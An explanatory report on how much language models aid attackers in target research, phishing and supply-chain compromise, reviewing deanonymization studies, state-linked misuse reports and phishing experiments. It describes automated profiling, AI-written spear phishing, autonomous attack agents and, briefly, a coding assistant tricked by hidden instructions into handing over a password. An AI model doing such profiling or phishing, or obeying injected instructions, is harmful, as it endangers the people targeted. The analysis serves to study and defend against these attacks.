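# How much AI helps attackers with social engineering, intelligence gathering and supply chain compromise

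## What are these attacks, and what does it mean for AI to give uplift?

Many cyberattacks exploit people and their trust in each other more than flaws in machines. An attacker studies a target, deceives someone, or tampers with something the target gets from somebody else. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text and code, can help with each. Security agencies, AI companies and academics have been trying to work out how much.

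Intelligence gathering, or reconnaissance, means researching a target to find a way in. Research that draws on public sources, such as staff pages, social media and conference talks, is usually called open-source intelligence, a term unrelated to open-source software.

Social engineering means getting access, money or information by deceiving people. The widest definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also covers fraud by someone who first wins the victim's trust. Phishing is sending the same deceptive message to many people, and spear phishing is tailoring the message to one person. In business email compromise, the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment redirected.

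A supply chain attack reaches its victims through a supplier. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, defines it as at least two attacks, one on the supplier and then one on the customer, and requires that both be targets (ENISA, 2021).

An invented case shows how one attack can combine intelligence gathering, social engineering and supply chain compromise. Ines is the maintainer of a small free package that formats dates, so she can accept changes to it and release new versions. She publishes it on a package registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI from which developers install shared code. A few thousand companies use it, mostly without knowing, because something else they installed depends on it. An attacker who wants to get into one of them, a payments firm, reads her blog and her public exchanges with users. He learns that she works alone, in the evenings, and has twice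 asked for sponsors, so he writes to her posing as the head of a foundation that funds work like hers. After they correspond for a week, she types her registry password into a page he controls. He releases a new version in her name containing hidden code, and the payments firm's systems install it automatically overnight, without anyone at the firm having received a suspicious email.

Something similar happened in March 2026 to axios, a JavaScript library with roughly 100 million weekly downloads (United Nations University, *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*). Its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in a post-mortem that Solar Designer (2026) excerpted for a security mailing list. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited him into a convincing workspace on Slack, a chat service for companies, and set up an online meeting. During the meeting he saw a notice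 that something on his computer was out of date, and what he installed gave the attackers control of the machine. The campaign took about two weeks, and the poisoned versions of axios stayed up for just under three hours. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the operation to a North Korean group that analysts track as UNC1069. Saayman wrote that the attackers had "cloned" the founder's likeness, which could equally mean an AI-made video or a copied profile photograph.

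Attackers can also get in through suppliers of hardware and services. ENISA's cases include Ledger, which makes hardware wallets, and Kaseya, which sells IT management, and the official US definition quoted by SecurityWeek covers hardware, software and managed services. But the evidence on AI is mostly about software, and most of the older attacks involved software too. In 66% of the 24 incidents ENISA studied, from January 2020 to early July 2021, the attackers targeted the supplier's code.

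### Three roles for AI

AI could turn up in Ines's story in quite different roles, and people often run them together.

- **AI helps a human attacker.** He has a chatbot summarise her posts and draft his messages, but he picks the target and makes the decisions.
- **An AI agent attacks on its own.** An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps toward a goal. It might do the research, keep up the correspondence and publish the poisoned release. A person may have chosen the payments firm, or nobody may have.
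- **An AI tool is the victim.** Ines's own coding assistant reads a message with instructions hidden in it and hands over her password. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025), counts such tricks among the ways into wider systems.

Strictly, uplift is the improvement AI makes to a human attacker's performance. When an AI agent carries out the attack, there may be no person whose performance improves, so the natural comparison is with what a human attacker would have achieved against the same target. In practice, the line between helper and agent blurs as attackers hand over more of the steps. An attack on Ines's assistant needs no AI on the attacker's side. It became possible because she adopted an AI tool, so counting it as an "AI-enabled attack" inflates estimates of how much AI helps attackers.

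### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference that AI access makes to what an attacker achieves. The baseline, which is what the same attacker achieves without useful AI help, is not zero. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that people in the no-AI group of an experiment should have web search, documentation and whatever else they would normally use, because otherwise the AI would seem more useful than it is.

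This is why an AI's ability to write a phishing email doesn't by itself show uplift. Criminals could already write them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent fraudster takes half an hour to write a message and 12 of every 100 recipients follow the link in it (a click rate of 12%). If an AI's message gets the same click rate, the AI hasn't improved the chance of success. But if the AI's message takes only one minute, the fraudster can produce thirty times as many in the same working day, which is also a form of uplift. If his own messages had also taken a minute, because he pasted them from an old template, he would gain nothing, even though the AI is just as capable.

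Safety testing often leaves out this comparison. In red-teaming, testers try to get harmful output from a model, and Vaccaro and colleagues complain that testing typically ends once the output appears. Red-teaming reports rarely cover what the same people could have done with a search engine.

The word "uplift" is also used in conflicting ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it to mean any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another. When a company reports "no significant uplift", readers therefore need to check what comparison it made.

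Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, divide uplift into kinds that can come separately:

- *Efficacy uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the chance that an attack succeeds. Ines is likelier to believe the foundation is real.
- *Volume uplift* is the factor by which AI raises the number of attacks, either because each attacker launches more of them or because new people join in. The attacker courts fifty maintainers at once.
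- *Target uplift* is the ability to attack larger or better defended victims. The attacker leaves Ines alone and goes for a project where several people must approve each release.

The fraudster with the one-minute email had volume uplift but no efficacy uplift. Target uplift is the hardest to measure. Murray and colleagues have no simple equation for it and instead look for it by comparing attacks on small and large victims of the same type.

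### Who is getting the help

The same tool helps some attackers more than others because they start from different baselines. A novice may write the victim's language poorly and not know whom to approach. A criminal group has templates, experience and a division of labour. A state can assign skilled staff to one target for weeks. Murray and colleagues grade attackers by operational capacity level, from OC1 (amateur attempts) to OC5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states), and estimate a baseline for each attack scenario.

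The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the same point in a forecast of January 2024, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It looked two years ahead and graded the expected help on a scale that runs minimal, moderate, plain "uplift", significant:

| Step | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
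| Social engineering, phishing, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from low base) |
| Moving through a network after the break-in | Minimal | Minimal | None |

These are analysts' judgements and are now old, but the words "from low base" matter for every later number. If AI raises a novice's success rate from 0.1% to 1% of attempts, that is a tenfold uplift. A professional who goes from 10% to 12% has an uplift of only 1.2 but is still far more dangerous per attempt. Novices are worth worrying about because there may be a great many of them.

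The ratio is undefined when the baseline is exactly zero. Vaccaro and colleagues then treat the uplift as infinite and call the result a "novel-capability flag", a sign that someone who could do nothing before can now do harm. The flag separates what AI makes possible from what it only makes easier, but it doesn't measure how much harm follows.

Baselines also become outdated. Murray and colleagues define theirs as a world where attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it, and they build it mostly from statistics for the two or three years before attackers widely adopted AI. Defences and criminal business models have changed since then for reasons unrelated to AI.

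### The attack chain and its hardest step

An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attack needs, from research on the target to the final harm. Security analysts have standard lists of these steps, but Ines's story is enough to show why attack chains matter for uplift.

Suppose the attack on Ines has four steps, with invented odds for each. The attacker has a 90% chance of learning enough about a suitable maintainer, a 10% chance of deceiving her, an 80% chance of getting a poisoned release out, and a 25% chance that the release reaches the payments firm before somebody notices. If every step must succeed, the odds multiply, and the attack works 1.8% of the time. If AI made the research perfect, the total would rise only to 2%, because that step already works 90% of the time. If AI instead raised the chance of deception from 10% to 40%, the total would rise to 7.2%, four times the baseline.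 The hardest step would then be getting the release to the victim unnoticed, and further improving the messages to Ines would bring diminishing returns.

Such a limiting step is called a bottleneck. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) look for bottlenecks by considering how much time, effort and knowledge a step takes and how well it scales to many targets. These factors matter even when a step almost always succeeds. If the research on each maintainer works almost every time but takes a skilled person three days, AI that does it in ten minutes barely changes the odds that any one attack succeeds, but it may multiply the number of attacks.

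So a striking demonstration of AI at one step can mean very little or a lot for the whole attack, depending on the step. A threat model keeps track of this with an explicit account of who attacks what, by which steps, with what chance of success and what harm. The multiplication is a simplification, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge about their own models, because it ignores partial success and steps that help an attack without being necessary.

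### What the evidence can show

**Controlled experiments on people** are the best evidence of whether AI *caused* a difference, because only they measure the baseline and the AI case side by side. Researchers randomly give some participants AI and withhold it from others, or randomly send people messages that a human or an AI wrote, and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes what can still go wrong. The measured outcome may be a poor stand-in for the outcome of interest, such as when researchers count clicks instead of thefts. The result may hold only for one model, one task and one type of participant. The no-AI group may also end up using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests in chemistry and biology, points out that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can open a chatbot at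 home. This tends to make uplift look smaller than it is. Researchers also can't ethically run a real fraud as an experiment, and Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing studies of harmful uplift are too small and often lack proper controls.

**Incident reports and insurance claims** come next, because they concern real attackers and real losses. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks from Google's threat analysts. Such records establish that attackers try AI tools and which steps they try them for, but no one knows how the same operations would have gone without AI. The records are also skewed, since, as Murray and colleagues note, attackers publish little beyond their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they detect and often don't report those. Insurance claims are more reliable on the size of losses, because an insurer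 has a reason to check the loss before paying. But they cover only those who bought insurance, and the victim usually cannot tell whether the fraudster used AI.

**Tests of models** are common because they are cheap to run, repeatable, and available soon after a new model is released. They establish what a model can do under laboratory conditions, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk depends just as much on whether attackers adopt the tool and what they stand to gain. Social engineering has a more basic problem, which is a lack of suitable tests. Murray and colleagues reviewed about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks, found none that suited the deception steps, and had to use scores on hacking exercises and software flaws as a stand-in. Those scores are weak evidence about whether Ines would believe a model's emails, because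 they measure skills such as solving cryptography puzzles.

**Expert estimates** are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because the experts mostly rely on the sources above. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the odds of success at each step. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently made without taking the baseline into account. Modellers still use such estimates because nobody has directly counted how many people attempt these attacks in a year, or measured how many more would try with better tools.

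## How does AI help an attacker find out about people and organisations?

Before Ines's attacker could write to her, he had to learn that she worked alone and wanted sponsors. This information was public but scattered across a blog and years of replies to users, and somebody had to read it all to find what would be useful for a fraud. One person can do that for one maintainer, but doing it for five hundred takes a staff. Attackers therefore had to choose between sending one message to many people and researching a few valuable targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) calls the protection this gave everyone else "practical obscurity", meaning that the facts can be found, but finding them takes too much work to do for many people. The paper is about people who post under pseudonyms, but the same obstacle protected Ines, who uses her own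 name.

### From scattered pages to a profile

A language model can take over most of the reading. With a search tool attached, it collects pages by running queries and following links. Older programs could also copy pages in bulk, but someone had to set them up for each site. Several people may share Ines's name, so the model compares employers, cities and dates to pick out the pages about her. It then condenses those pages into a short profile. It can also infer things she never wrote down, such as that she probably has a day job if she answers users only after nine in the evening.

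Organisations leave similar traces. Job adverts name the software a firm runs, suppliers publicise their customers, professional profiles show who reports to whom, and public code shows which packages a product depends on. An attacker who combines these can work out the payments firm's reporting lines, suppliers and software, including its dependence on Ines's package.

Researchers have tested these skills mostly on defenders' work, such as spotting which Twitter posts concern a security threat. In a 2024 study by Shafee and colleagues, cited in *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), chatbots achieved F1 scores of up to 0.94 on that task. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that were relevant with the share of relevant posts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. A model that anyone can download and run privately scored 0.90, according to the review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source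 Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026). An attacker who used such a model to avoid monitoring by an AI company would therefore have given up little performance on this task. The models did much worse at extracting names and technical details from text, which is a serious weakness in a tool for building profiles. But these chatbots are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

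### Inferring what people leave out

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of whether language models can infer personal details from text. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including age, occupation, income and location. In one of their examples, a writer complains about an intersection where he always gets stuck waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that he was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

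The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right about 95% of the time. The researchers had found the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, which took about 112 hours, or about 13 minutes per profile. They estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as a human and took 1/240 of the time, which would be about half an hour for the whole set.

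The 85% measures only agreement with careful human readers, who could themselves be wrong about the people behind the accounts. The researchers also drew the comments from forums likely to contain personal details, and they had rated nearly three quarters of the labels in the two easiest of five difficulty grades. But the models came close to the human readers using only the text, while the humans could also see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine on the hardest cases. Removing explicit personal details with anonymisation software didn't stop the models, because they also picked up on things like regional slang.

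Later work automated more of the process. Lermen and colleagues cite AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents that Du and colleagues built in 2025. It extracted personal attributes with 85–92% accuracy, but Du and colleagues still searched LinkedIn by hand to match those attributes to a real name.

### Putting a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues automated that last part too. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn pages in their profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, and gave what remained to an AI agent with web search, which could name somebody or abstain.

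The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a *recall* of 67%. When it named somebody, it was right 90% of the time, which is its *precision*. Each profile cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. The researchers say the agent did in minutes what could take a human investigator hours, but they didn't give the same profiles to human investigators, so the experiment doesn't measure how the agent compares with a skilled person.

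These people had also chosen to be findable, and Lermen and colleagues say the edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A harder test used interviews with scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, and the researchers judged nine of those names correct. They had to check the matches by hand and couldn't be certain of them.

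A second set of experiments went in the opposite direction, from a known person to an unknown account. This is arguably more useful for social engineering, because an attacker who has already picked an employee can look for what that employee writes when he thinks nobody knows him. The task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The researchers set the bar at 99% precision and compared three methods:

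| Method | Correct accounts found |
|---|---|
| Older statistical matching on listed attributes | 0.1% |
| AI summaries, matched by similarity of meaning | 4.4% |
| The same, with a model then reasoning about the closest candidates | 45.1% |

Most of the gain comes from the last row of the table. Finding a hundred people who resemble the target is fairly easy, but working out which of them, if any, is the right one used to need a human. The table compares the models with older software, so it shows what attackers can now automate. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognise, and that what has changed is the cost. In the previous section's terms, that is mostly volume uplift. It may become efficacy uplift for an attacker who previously did no research, if tailored messages work better than generic ones. The phishing experiments test this,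 and in one of them, which Lermen and colleagues cite, AI agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of the targets.

### What state-linked users asked for

AI companies can see some of what attackers type into their models, and Google's analysts publish what they find in a recurring report. The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several groups that used Google's Gemini models to research targets.

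Most of the requests were mundane. APT42, which works for the Iranian government, looked for official email addresses and researched targets' possible business partners to find a believable reason for getting in touch. It also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that the target would respond to. The North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, collected job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group added that attackers had asked models for the hierarchy of departments such as finance and human resources at large companies, and for the companies' relationships with outside firms. One attacker wanted the exact make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the target using it.

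It is harder to say what they gained. The clearest link between research and attack comes from UNC6418, a group that Google hasn't attributed to any country. It used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Temp.HEX, a China-based group, compiled details on individuals in Pakistan. Google saw no attack follow directly from that research, although the group later included similar targets in a campaign.

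So attackers did sometimes use the research in real operations. But a recruiter could find most of this information with an ordinary search engine, and UNC2970 had been posing as recruiters anyway. Google said in February that language models had become essential to government-backed groups for tasks including targeting, and that it had seen no "breakthrough capabilities" from them. Both can be true if the groups now do familiar work faster. Google also sees activity on its own products most clearly, so the cases are weak evidence about attackers who use private models.

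Attackers have since given some of the technical research to AI agents. In May, Google's analysts described how a suspected China-linked group had used agents against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. The agents chose between scanning tools on their own and kept a running record of the systems they found. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* reports that in an August 2026 campaign, attackers used language models to list organisations running PaperCut, a print management product, and targeted hundreds of them. This differs from profiling Ines because the attackers cared which software a victim ran and hardly at all who worked there. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's group, said that attackers mostly still exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and at much greater scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using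 AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*).

### Sorting what was stolen

Attackers still have intelligence work to do after a break-in. Someone who copies a company's mail archive may have millions of messages, perhaps in a language they can't read, and the useful ones may be a handful that show who approves payments or which invoice is due next week. Much of the theft's value is lost if nobody has time to find them. A model that can profile a stranger from forum posts can do the same with private mail, and Staab and colleagues included leaked chat logs and internal communications in their account of the threat.

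There are signs that attackers use AI to process stolen data. Google's analysts reported in November 2026 that China-linked attackers were using language models to turn stolen data into intelligence products (am730's *Google威脅情報報告*). This fits an earlier assessment by Recorded Future (2025), a security company, that China's military and defence industry had very likely adapted language models for intelligence tasks such as processing data and drafting reports. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a more commercial example, a server on which an automated system called "Recon" organised and checked more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including access keys for cloud and AI services.

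I give the "Recon" case less weight than its size suggests, because access keys tend to have recognisable formats and ordinary software can already sort and test them. A model should help most with reading a million emails for meaning. The public evidence shows that attackers have used models for this, but doesn't measure how much faster or better the attackers became.

### Wrong people, thin traces and older tools

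Someone who posts little is still hard to identify. Lermen and colleagues tested this on Reddit users who discuss films. They split each user's posts between two groups of forums, then tried to match the two halves. At 90% precision, they matched 48.1% of users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films in both halves, but only 3.1% of those with one film in common.

Mistaken identity becomes a bigger problem when the person may not be in the data at all. In the LinkedIn experiment every target had a Hacker News account to find, whereas a real attacker doesn't know whether Ines has a second account. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what this does to precision:

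$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot TPR}{\pi \cdot TPR + \pi \cdot FMR + (1-\pi) \cdot FPIR}$$

Here π is the share of targets who have a matching account. TPR is the share of those whom the attack matches correctly, and FMR is the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people *without* an account for whom the attack names one anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that TPR is 50% and FMR and FPIR are both 2%. If every target has an account, 96% of the attacker's matches are right. If only one target in a hundred has one, only 20% are right, at the same TPR, FMR and FPIR.

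An attacker can reduce false matches by accepting only the most confident ones. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their method would still find about 9% of those who did, and 90% of the matches it accepted would be correct. By their formula, this requires the attack to wrongly match no more than about one in a million people who have no matching account. The estimate looks poorly supported, because they tested only 5,000 such people, far too few to measure so low a rate.

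Models also produce invented and outdated facts, which is why *CyberThreat-Eval* calls for human oversight of this kind of work. These errors matter little to a fraudster who writes to a thousand maintainers, because a wrong profile loses him only one email. But a spy who has one chance to approach an official has to check the profile, since praising a talk she never gave may alert her. Checking takes up some of the skilled hours that the model saved.

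Finally, attackers already had search engines and data brokers, companies that compile and sell personal records. An attacker who only wants a home address or phone number may get it from a broker without AI. AI adds more where the information sits in ordinary prose that no broker has turned into a record, such as Ines's remarks about needing sponsors. Even there, some of the gain comes from the search tool. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the agent's contribution from the search engine's in their web experiment.

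## How well do AI-written messages deceive people?

A cheap profile of Ines helps her attacker only if a message based on it works better than the one he would have sent without it. Researchers test this by sending harmless phishing messages to real people and counting how many click the link. The two main experiments seem to contradict each other. AI-written messages got less than half the click rate of a human expert's in one, but matched the experts' rate in the other.

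### An experiment on 7,700 university staff

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. The researchers gave their software only email addresses. It searched the web for each address and downloaded the first five pages it found. Language models then extracted the information about that person, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email, usually a conference invitation, an offer to collaborate or other academic business. The models had only 3 to 14 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics card, so an attacker could run them privately.

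Only 4,010 of the employees had public information linked to their address. The researchers sent 3,310 of them an AI-personalised email. A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote emails by hand to another 100, picked at random, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else got either a generic password-reset notice based on the university's earlier training or a generic staff survey invitation written by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model.

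| Message | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by humans | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The two generic messages did about equally badly, with 3.9% between them. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from Bethany and colleagues at another university with about 9,000 people, where AI-written phishing that seemed to come from inside the university did as well as messages by communications professionals. So having AI write a generic message made it little or no more effective, and the gain at TU Braunschweig came with tailoring the message.

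Czybik and colleagues report that gain as a factor of 2.74, but dividing the AI rate of 10.0% by the generic rate of 3.9% gives only 2.56. They don't explain the difference, but their detailed results give 2.74 if you count all the personalised messages, including the 99 that the human expert wrote. Of those 3,276 messages, 354 led to a click. The larger factor therefore includes clicks on messages that AI didn't write. The 10.0% is clicks per message sent, while the other rates are clicks per message delivered. Per message delivered, the AI rate is 10.4% and the factor is about 2.6.

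A more serious problem is that both factors come from comparing different kinds of people. About 85% of the people who received a generic message had no public information online, and they clicked on generic messages less often than people with public information. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people with public information. Of the 547 messages that arrived, 32 (5.9%) led to a click. Compared with this group, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8. Because the group produced only 32 clicks, the true factor could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 2.5.

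Even this result may somewhat overstate the benefit of personalisation, because the personalised emails also had different topics. Staff had seen password-reset notices in training before, but probably not fake conference invitations. In two 2024 training campaigns, human-written templates had success rates of 5.3% among academic staff and 7.0% among other staff, so the AI emails were a modest improvement on what the university had already seen.

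The gain from personalisation also depended on how much the software had found about the person. People with short and medium-length profiles clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of the personalised emails. Those with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3%, barely more than the 5.5% for generic messages in the same group. Czybik and colleagues suspect that the models paraphrased more when given more material and drifted away from the person's interests. But the emails differed little. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Perhaps people with long public profiles get so many conference invitations that they ignore them.

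### The study behind "12% to 54%"

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested 101 people whom they had recruited around universities with flyers, mailing lists and a $5 gift card. The participants had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, and they expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

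| Group | Clicked | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Fully automated AI | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

For the two AI groups, an agent based on GPT-4o searched the web and compiled a profile of each participant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the email. As mentioned earlier, 88% of the profiles were accurate and useful. Another 8% covered the right person but contained little information, and 4% covered the wrong person. An attacker who starts with only a name should expect more mistakes, since the agent already had everyone's affiliation and field. In the last group, two of the researchers checked each email and could correct it. They changed the text of about half the emails, mostly by a word or two, and this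 made no visible difference to the click rate.

ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reports the security company Kaseya's claim that AI-generated phishing has a 54% click rate, compared with 12% for standard malicious messages. The article doesn't name the study, but the figures match this one. A reader would naturally conclude that AI makes phishing more than four times as effective.

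The 12% group received a spam email offering a paid research workshop, which the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and toned down until email services let it through. A more or less convincing spam email would have produced a different click rate. The AI-written emails reached 54%, about 4.7 times the rate for the spam, but those written by human experts also reached 54%. The 4.7 figure would be relevant to a criminal who could otherwise only have sent that spam, but it relies on just three clicks in the spam group.

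The tie with the experts is also weaker evidence than it sounds. With groups of about 25, the results are compatible with AI being anywhere from 25 percentage points worse than the experts to 25 points better. Besides, the experts sent the same email to all 24 people in their group instead of writing to each one individually. In it, an esteemed researcher from a top university offered a few places on an interdisciplinary project. In 11 of the copies, the link accidentally ran on over several lines of text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13. This difference may well be chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' email would have had a click rate below 54% without it.

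### Why AI tied with experts only once

The two studies compared AI with different kinds of human work. Czybik and colleagues, in Braunschweig, compared it with spear phishing by an expert who tailored every email to its recipient. Heiding and colleagues compared it with a good template, a single email that experts had tailored to a whole group. They did not test what those experts could have done with half an hour per person.

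The AI was also stronger in the second study, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, among the best models of their time. The researchers had worked hard on the prompts, which ran to more than 2,000 characters and included established persuasion techniques. Czybik and colleagues chose to simulate an attacker who uses small private models and doesn't refine his prompts much. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles than the small models had.

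Differences between the recipients explain most of the gap in overall click rates. Heiding's recipients had signed up to receive emails, and 54% clicked on an attractive research offer, which was the sort of message they were expecting. Czybik's recipients were staff who were on the alert for phishing because they had received a warning, with training material, a week before the first phishing email, and 4% clicked on a password notice.

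The topic of a message also matters a lot. TechRadar's *Watch out — these are the phishing scams* reports click rates from training exercises that customers of Kaspersky, a security company, ran on its software. Messages about human resources and company news averaged 22%, a message announcing new AI technology got 45%, and one about a sanitary inspection got 92%. The exercises weren't a controlled experiment, but click rates varied far more between topics than between AI and human writers in any of the studies, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons of click rates across studies.

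Comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them. In both, AI-tailored messages worked better than generic ones. Whether AI matches an expert seems to depend on which model the attacker has and how much time the expert takes.

### Older tests and newer models

In 2023, Heiding and a partly different team ran a similar experiment with 112 participants. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary, emails from GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%, while emails that humans wrote using psychological techniques got up to 79%. Between the two Heiding studies, the AI rate rose by only 10 points, while the human rate fell by 25. Human experts presumably didn't get that much worse, so much of the change must come from different emails and different recipients. The two studies are therefore poor evidence that AI caught up within a year or so.

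The evidence that the drafts improved is somewhat better. Heiding and colleagues judged that 25% of the AI emails from 2023 needed no changes, compared with 71% in the later study. However, they were grading their own tool's output and knew which year each email came from.

IBM reported in 2023 that, in its own test, 14% of recipients clicked on a human-written phishing email and 11% on an AI-written one. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, has repeatedly compared AI with its own red team, staff who play the attackers. It found the AI 31% less effective than the red team in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025. The trend is plausible, but both companies sell security and benefit when customers worry about phishing. Hoxhunt also built both sides of its comparison.

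KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports on a newer comparison from Brigham Young University, in which AI-generated messages fooled people about 28% of the time and human-written ones 21%. Participants could tell which was which only 52% of the time, about as well as by guessing. KSL doesn't explain what counted as being fooled or who wrote the human messages, so these figures are limited evidence that AI-written messages deceive people more often.

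Both main experiments appeared in 2026 but used models released no later than early 2025. Today's models are considerably better at research and writing, so the results probably understate what an attacker could now do. Czybik and colleagues treat the human expert's 24.2% as an upper bound for more advanced models. I see no strong reason for that, since the figure comes from one person spending seven minutes per email.

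### When personal details help

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), also at Brigham Young, studied the effect of tailoring more closely. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write each of them eight phishing emails at four levels of personalisation. The first level used only the workplace. The second added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a coworker's name and a shared project. The participants knew all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and chose what they would do with it.

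Average ratings rose from 56.6 at the first level to 64.3 at the fourth, and the share of emails whose link people said they would open rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. For opening links, only the fourth level was clearly better than the first. People may not act at work as they say they would in a survey, so the differences between levels matter more than the percentages. Those differences are fairly modest, given that the model had correct information from the victims themselves.

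KSL's report says that messages mentioning a coworker are 2.3 times more likely to get a click than those from a generic organisation. This looks like a misreading of an odds ratio. Francia and colleagues found that the *odds* of choosing to click were 2.29 times higher at the fourth level than at the first. At probabilities this high, odds ratios make differences look larger than they are. Going from 31.9% to 43.0% is an increase by a factor of about 1.35. The figures were 47.3% for messages that mentioned a coworker and 31.0% for those from a department or other entity, a factor of about 1.5.

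The participants' explanations show why more detail doesn't always help. Of their comments on personal details, 220 were favourable and 109 unfavourable. One person was asked to bring lesson plans, which they never write. Another heard from an "events coordination team" that didn't exist at their company. A message with correct details can also come through the wrong channel, for example when a colleague would have shared the document on Microsoft Teams. Public sources rarely describe such habits, so an outside attacker may be unable to get them right, with or without AI.

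Attackers may also need very little information about a person to get most of the benefit of tailoring a message. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) had models write phishing emails based on 200 people's public Instagram posts. Posts beyond the first ten or so added hardly any information, and the emails typically included only one or two real facts about the person. The models invented most of the other names and details. People still found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry database. But like the "12% to 54%" comparison, this one sets tailored AI messages against whatever criminals happened to send, so it doesn't show what a human could have written from the same posts.

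### What a click costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on searches and computing for 4,010 personalised emails, or $0.03 each. At the click rates in their study, an attacker who sent 1,000 AI-written emails at that price would pay $30 and get 100 clicks. Writing the emails by hand would get 242 clicks but cost $10,000, assuming each takes twenty minutes of work at $30 an hour. Each click would cost $0.30 with AI and about $41 by hand.

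The figure of twenty minutes per email is an assumption. The expert in the study needed only seven, which would lower the cost to about $14 a click. Heiding and colleagues took 34 minutes per person when they tried to match the depth of their tool's research by hand, which would raise it to about $70. AI is far cheaper in every case. The uplift is mostly in volume, because few attackers have the 333 hours needed to write 1,000 emails at twenty minutes each.

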